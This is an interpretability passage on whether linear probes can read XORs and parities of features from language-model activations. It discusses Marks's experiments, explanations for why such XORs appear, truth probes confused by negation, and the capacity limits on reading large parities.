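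The probes could detect which name came first, whether the statement contained "not" and whether the statement was true. They could also detect the XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. One XOR, which has no obvious use, was true when exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared. Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end, and when he added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text.

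High accuracy matters here because a probe that reads only the two original features can reach 75% when all four combinations of them are equally common. The probe can compute OR, which is true when at least one feature is present, with a weighted sum and a threshold. OR matches XOR in every combination except the one where both features are present. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that the network has computed the XOR.

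This baseline explains the weaker results reported in replies to Marks. One commenter tried a different model with the same two names and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes read each feature with more than 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in this result. Another commenter tested Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, and found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, after 16,000 training steps.

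### By accident or because it is useful

Shah's argument from usefulness follows from the Fourier expansion. Any function of two features is a weighted sum of a constant, the two features and their parity. If a network represents both features and their XOR, its later layers can compute any function of the two linearly. Another commenter added that early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will use, so computing many in advance might be worthwhile.

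The XOR may also be a by-product of other computation. Suppose a network represents "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "is Michael Jordan", each as 0 or 1. The third is the AND of the other two, and

XOR = first + last − 2 × AND.

A probe can therefore read the XOR even though the network never needed it. Marks thought the most likely explanation was a looser version of this, in which a probe adds up many features, each weakly related to some combination of the original two. A commenter proposed that a network computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and that a probe can pick up this difference.

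Marks shuffled the model's weights to test whether random computation would be enough to produce the XOR. Probes could still identify the names and the word "not", but they did no better than 75% on the XOR. A commenter who tried small random networks found that the XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Random computation can sometimes produce XORs, then, but it doesn't seem to explain Marks's results.

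*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. There are 4,950 pairs and only 1,000 hidden units, and every unit contributed to every answer. Each unit gave every input one of two possible weights, so for any two inputs the units fall into four classes. Different weighted sums of these classes give every function of the two inputs, including AND and XOR, all with some error, so training on ANDs alone can make XORs readable. Newgas saw a similar pattern with random first-layer weights.

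The same explanation does not extend easily to large parities. Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, there would be 1,024 possible classes of units, more than there are units.

### When a probe confuses a feature with an XOR

XORs can mislead an analyst who is trying to read a different feature from a network. Suppose a probe learns to recognise true statements from examples that never contain "not". Truth and the XOR of truth with the presence of "not" are identical on those examples, so the probe may rely on either, but they always disagree on statements that contain "not". Marks calculated that if the network represented both equally strongly, the probe's accuracy on statements with "not" would fall to 50%.

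Probes often carry over to new data much better than that. Newgas suggests this is because reading an XOR from the small network takes weights twice as large in total as reading a single input. Methods for fitting probes usually penalise large weights, so they favour the single input. In Marks's experiments, a probe for truth fitted to the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, but one fitted to statements without "not" carried over less well to statements with it.

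In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The direction gave a true statement a higher score than a false one 98.1% of the time for affirmative statements but only 7.9% of the time for negated ones, an almost complete reversal. Vicidomini's figures also imply that the XOR of truth and negation was about 1.6 times as strong as truth itself, assuming the truth signal was equally strong in both kinds of statement.

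However, this XOR has a natural meaning. "Paris is not in France" is false because the claim it denies is true. The truth of the statement, the presence of "not" and the truth of the claim without "not" are related like the three coins with an even number of tails: each is the XOR of the other two. Which two we treat as basic features is again a choice of variables.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) also found truth and negation encoded together in Llama-2-7B. But *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that for some statements, including comparisons of two numbers, true and false differ along a general truth direction but not along the one that depends on negation. Models therefore don't represent this XOR for every kind of statement.

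### What probes cannot find

A probe's failure does not prove that a network lacks a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes from several counterexamples that networks use some features they don't represent linearly. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use what the probe reads. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer trained to find one digit of a number in a given base. Probes could read the intermediate results of the obvious method almost perfectly, but some of those results were already substantially readable before training.

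The size of the network also limits how many large parities can be read from it. If the input bits are fair and independent, the shares of each parity's variance that a linear readout of the activations can explain, summed over all parities, cannot exceed the number of activations plus one. A layer with 5,120 activations could therefore provide exact linear readouts of at most 5,121 of the 1.7 × 10¹³ parities of ten bits among 100. A classifier can do somewhat better because it only has to get the sign right. But a commenter on Marks's work proved that classifying every parity of N features without error takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions, which is more than 5,120 when N is 25.

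An analyst also needs labels to fit a probe. To look for an unknown parity of ten bits, the analyst would have to calculate labels for each candidate group of bits and fit a separate probe to each, which would take more work than checking each group's average product directly. Even the right labels would help only if the network had already computed the parity or something close to it. If the training data contained no simpler clues to a large parity, gradient descent would probably never have found it, so a linear probe would not detect it.
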